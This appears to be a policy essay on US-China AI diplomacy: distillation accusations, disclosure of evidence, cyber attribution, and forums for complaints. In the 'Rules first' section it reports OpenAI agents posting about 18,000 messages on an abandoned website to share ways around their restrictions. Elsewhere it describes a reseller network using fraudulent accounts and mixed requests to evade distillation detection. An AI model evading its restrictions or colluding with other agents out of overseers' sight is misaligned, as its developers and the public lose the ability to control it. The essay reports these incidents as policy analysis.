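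Carnegie and Carson then examined 13 nuclear weapons programs that the United States knew about after the late 1960s. The United States concealed what it knew about the programs in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq. In all five cases, American officials thought that the country would not give up its program and that other countries might respond by seeking nuclear weapons. The United States shared its information about the other eight programs. One was in Brazil, which was unlikely to stop, but whose neighbor Argentina did not seem likely to race it to a bomb.

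Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon, and Kissinger thought the United States could not make it disarm. He advised Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. American officials feared that if the weapons became known, Arab states would seek their own or ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and countries outside the region would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty.

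These documents show what American leaders feared, which is weaker evidence that publicity would have had those effects. The New York Times reported on the Israeli arsenal in 1970, and no wave of new nuclear states followed. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that too much concealment weakens a rule, because governments begin to suspect undisclosed violations. Their study counts private warnings to other governments as publicity, so its cases don't show that a public accusation works better than a private one.

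The argument applies only partly to distillation, since no treaty forbids it, but an accusation can still draw attention to the practice. When the United States named six Chinese companies in September 2026 and did not punish them, other developers could conclude that they could copy an American model with little risk of a penalty. Not punishing the companies probably protected the AI talks, but it may have encouraged more copying.

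### What the evidence costs the accuser

Evidence can also lose its value once the accused has seen it. If a government publishes an intercepted call, the callers can change phones. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma, because publishing the evidence that would convict a violator also helps the violator hide. In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States published photographs of Soviet missile sites. The photographs won President Kennedy wide support, but in a March 1963 memorandum the CIA complained that American intelligence had revealed so much that the Soviets would know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future."

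Companies face the same dilemma over how much evidence to publish. Anthropic looks for distillation by comparing patterns in the traffic to its models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that, to avoid detection, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. If Anthropic published exactly how it recognized these accounts, the next ones would be harder to find.

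Governments may share more intelligence about violations with an international organization that can keep it secret. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to a summary of the article, they found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to attribute these changes to secrecy alone. Confidentiality also has a political drawback, because governments with good intelligence can choose which violations to report.

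No such organization exists for AI. In a bilateral forum, the accuser would have to show its evidence to the accused, which has the most to gain from learning how to avoid detection. American and Soviet officials had less of this problem in their compliance commission, because each side knew the other was watching by satellite. A neutral laboratory could in principle compare a company's records with a suspect model and report only its conclusion. But American companies would have to trust it with their customer records, and Chinese companies with unreleased models, so neither side is likely to agree soon.

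### Why governments publish cyber attributions

If revealing evidence is so damaging, governments need a good reason to do it. They may want to define acceptable behavior, prepare the ground for sanctions or persuade allies to act with them. They may also want potential victims to protect themselves. Anne Neuberger, when she led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said that network managers repair a flaw sooner when they learn that a foreign intelligence service is using it. An agency may also publish a success to defend its budget. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff argues that public attribution serves different functions in the short, medium and long term.

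The accused government cannot easily tell which purpose an accusation serves. The American agencies' advisory on distillation was mostly defensive advice for companies, but Chinese officials could read it as preparation for sanctions.

Publicly exposing hackers seems to disrupt them more than it deters them. A research group at Columbia University studied disclosures about nine hacking groups and found that exposure caused pauses in their operations but did not stop similar behavior. If an accusation brings only a pause, a government gives up less by delaying the accusation during a delicate negotiation. But the delay leaves victims vulnerable for longer, unless officials warn them privately.

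Governments can delay an accusation when they alone control the evidence. On April 13, 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its network. The Netherlands waited until October 4 to announce this and used the time to coordinate with Britain and the United States. Many other governments supported the accusation within a day. AI companies have made such delays harder. Anthropic published its own reports on Chinese spying and distillation, so American officials could choose whether to adopt the accusations but could not keep them from the public.

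### Do talks reward the accused?

Opponents of engagement worry that talks give the accused government the standing of a partner without changing its conduct. That government can then ask for concessions to keep the talks going. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, warned that China could ask the United States to delay arms sales to Taiwan in exchange for meetings with Chinese officials. In AI talks, the obvious concession would be looser limits on advanced chips.

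There is some evidence of such pressure. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, described chips as the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI dialogue. That comes close to an invitation to link chips to the dialogue. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) complained that the White House did not mention chip controls in its April memorandum on distillation. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid upsetting the summit in Beijing, then about two weeks away, but offered this only as a possible explanation.

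The best reply is that the United States tightened its chip rules on November 16, 2026, nearly two months after the AI talks in New York and three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. It had loosened the rules on Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, when there were no AI talks to protect and the US government stood to receive a quarter of the proceeds. China dislikes the controls, but it did not accept this relaxation as a reward and told its customs officers to keep the chips out. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the Fudan researchers wrote that Nvidia had delivered none.

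Some advocates of penalties also want to keep the talks. In March 2026 an analyst at the Law Reform Institute proposed in Just Security that the United States put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its export blacklist, then move in stages to full financial sanctions if they did not stop. Each stage would have clear conditions for reversal. The analyst also wanted a narrow exception for AI safety dialogues, so that the blacklist would not accidentally prevent experts from discussing risks with the listed companies. Such an exception would solve a legal problem for American participants, but it would not make China want to attend.

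A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would allow but not require the president to sanction companies that copy American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, that discretion creates leverage, because the president can delay or drop a penalty in exchange for better conduct. The threat in the numerical example works the same way. But the bill would also require a public list of the companies responsible, so officials could not bargain over whether to accuse a company publicly, even if a quiet settlement were possible.

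### What each side can learn by talking

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talks serve the national interest. She said at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In her view, Americans who refuse to talk cut themselves off from learning about China's failures and vulnerabilities. By this argument, an accusation is not a reason to refuse talks, because a government has more need to understand a rival it distrusts.

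Chu also spoke of learning how to exploit those vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who hear that will be careful about what they reveal, and they can use the same meetings to study the United States. Americans can already learn a good deal about Chinese models without talks, because developers publish many of them for anyone to download. Official talks are more useful for learning what Chinese leaders fear and who in Beijing makes decisions about AI, but only if officials do more than read prepared statements.

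### Does Washington want safety or advantage?

Chinese officials and scholars often say that American accusations are meant to hold China back. Fudan University's center for AI governance argued this at length in *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It pointed out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models without being accused of theft. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after developers noticed.

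The Cursor example is the weakest, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on. The Just Security analyst answered the broader charge of hypocrisy by arguing that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, while the Chinese companies allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access limits. The Fudan authors offer no other explanation for those accounts, but they fairly point out that distillation cannot account for the new model designs that Chinese developers have published.

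Americans' statements about the talks themselves give a firmer basis for suspecting American motives. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead," and that it would spread American values through its rules for AI. That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for cooperation with China and slower AI development, but also for continued limits on China's chips. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," ABC News reported.

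Amodei and Bessent may both sincerely want safety as well as an American lead. Mixed motives don't make an accusation false or a danger imaginary, but they give Chinese officials reason to ask whether a proposed safety rule would bind both countries equally. The United States could address that concern better by accepting the same tests and reporting duties for its own companies than by denying that it wants to win.

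### Warnings between governments that distrust each other

Sun Chenghao avoids the question of motives by arguing that an alert system needs shared vulnerability, not strategic trust. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom and transport networks exposed. Lee thinks this sense of vulnerability gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. In the same forum, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests going further and considering whether China could use such models for defense.

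Both governments are vulnerable, so both would want a warning, but they also have to believe it. Suppose a swarm of AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, and American officials called to say that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese officials would have to decide whether this was true or a cover for American spies. They would want technical details, such as the addresses the agents were using, to check the story and stop the attack, but the same details might show them how to attack the American company.

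Sun is therefore right about setting up a channel and probably right about simple warnings, which the receiver can easily check. Harder cases require some trust, or at least evidence that can replace it. Accusations of AI-assisted spying matter most in these cases, because a government that has spent months hearing or making them is more likely to suspect that an accident was deliberate.

### Rules first, grievances later

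The columnist Imran Khalid wanted the United States and China to agree on shared rules before they argued about grievances. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), written just before the September talks, he noted that the year's worst incidents with rogue agents involved American systems. In one, OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German website, where they shared ways to get around their restrictions. Khalid argued that cyberattacks and incidents like this were problems for both governments, while distillation was an American complaint that could damage the talks.

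He thought the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 belonged on the agenda, as a reason to agree on what AI companies must detect, record and report. He also wanted the governments to decide which civilian infrastructure should be off limits, and what each should do when an AI system acts without orders. Such rules would also cover American conduct, including the National Security Agency's reported plans to use Mythos for hacking.

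Khalid also doubted the charge that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on July 1, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that two weeks was too short to collect the data and train such a model. His objection is strong against the claim that Fable's answers shaped most of K3, but weaker against the smaller claim that Moonshot used them to improve a nearly finished model. That access was "restored" also implies that some people had it before July 1.

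The main objection to Khalid's sequence is that the grievances may never be discussed. A government that benefits from copying has an incentive to spend years defining terms, and each new agreement gives the accuser more to lose by raising the old complaint. The United States could limit that risk by setting a date for discussing distillation or by keeping a penalty available. The sequence also helps the accuser, because a government that has helped write a rule finds it harder to call enforcement of it a smear. The UN norms on hacking somewhat strengthened later American complaints in this way.

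### Where to raise a complaint

The United States and China could make complaints a regular agenda item in their AI dialogue. Technical experts would then hear the complaints, and the accused government could correct a problem without publicly admitting it. But the loudest dispute could take over every meeting, and officials might come to protest instead of sharing information. In Sebenius's terms, the governments would be adding an issue that could destroy an agreement they both want.

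A separate forum for accusations would protect the dialogue. The United States and China separated complaints about cybercrime from talks on rules in 2015, but both sets of talks lapsed within a few years, so the precedent is modest. The separation would be incomplete if Bessent and He Lifeng ran both forums, since either could cancel a meeting in one over a quarrel in the other.

The best forum for a complaint probably depends on what it alleges. Accusations of theft fit better in trade or law enforcement talks, where governments are used to arguing about property and where any penalty would be settled anyway. A complaint that a model lacks safeguards belongs in the safety dialogue, where testers can examine it. Neither belongs in the incident channel, because officials need to answer messages there quickly and without preparing a defense.

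A private forum would not by itself keep accusations out of the news. Uren wrote that in April 2026 the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about distillation and at the same time told American diplomats to warn other governments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander." Washington would have to stop publicizing its complaints for a while to find out whether China responds better to private ones, and Congress and the companies might not allow that.

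### Keeping contact through unofficial dialogue

Unofficial dialogue on AI continued while official talks were absent. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, had taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years by mid-2026, so that dialogue began well before the Geneva talks of 2024 and continued through the gap that followed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings, brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Beijing in March 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, when the two governments were holding no AI talks.

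It is much harder to show that these meetings changed what governments did. Officials resumed talks in 2026 after a summit and the alarm over Mythos, either of which could explain the decision on its own. Unofficial groups may have prepared ideas that officials later used, such as shared definitions of dangerous behavior. But most accounts of their influence come from participants, who are inclined to think their work was worthwhile.

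Governments also influence unofficial meetings. Chinese scholars who discuss national security with Americans usually need their government's approval. This makes them useful for carrying messages, but Beijing could also stop them from attending. American participants risk being misled. During the Sverdlovsk dispute, Soviet experts gave scientists a false explanation that some found convincing. A company engineer or retired official can test an idea that a diplomat could not safely raise. But only a government can promise that its agencies will answer a warning, so unofficial dialogue cannot replace an incident channel during a crisis.
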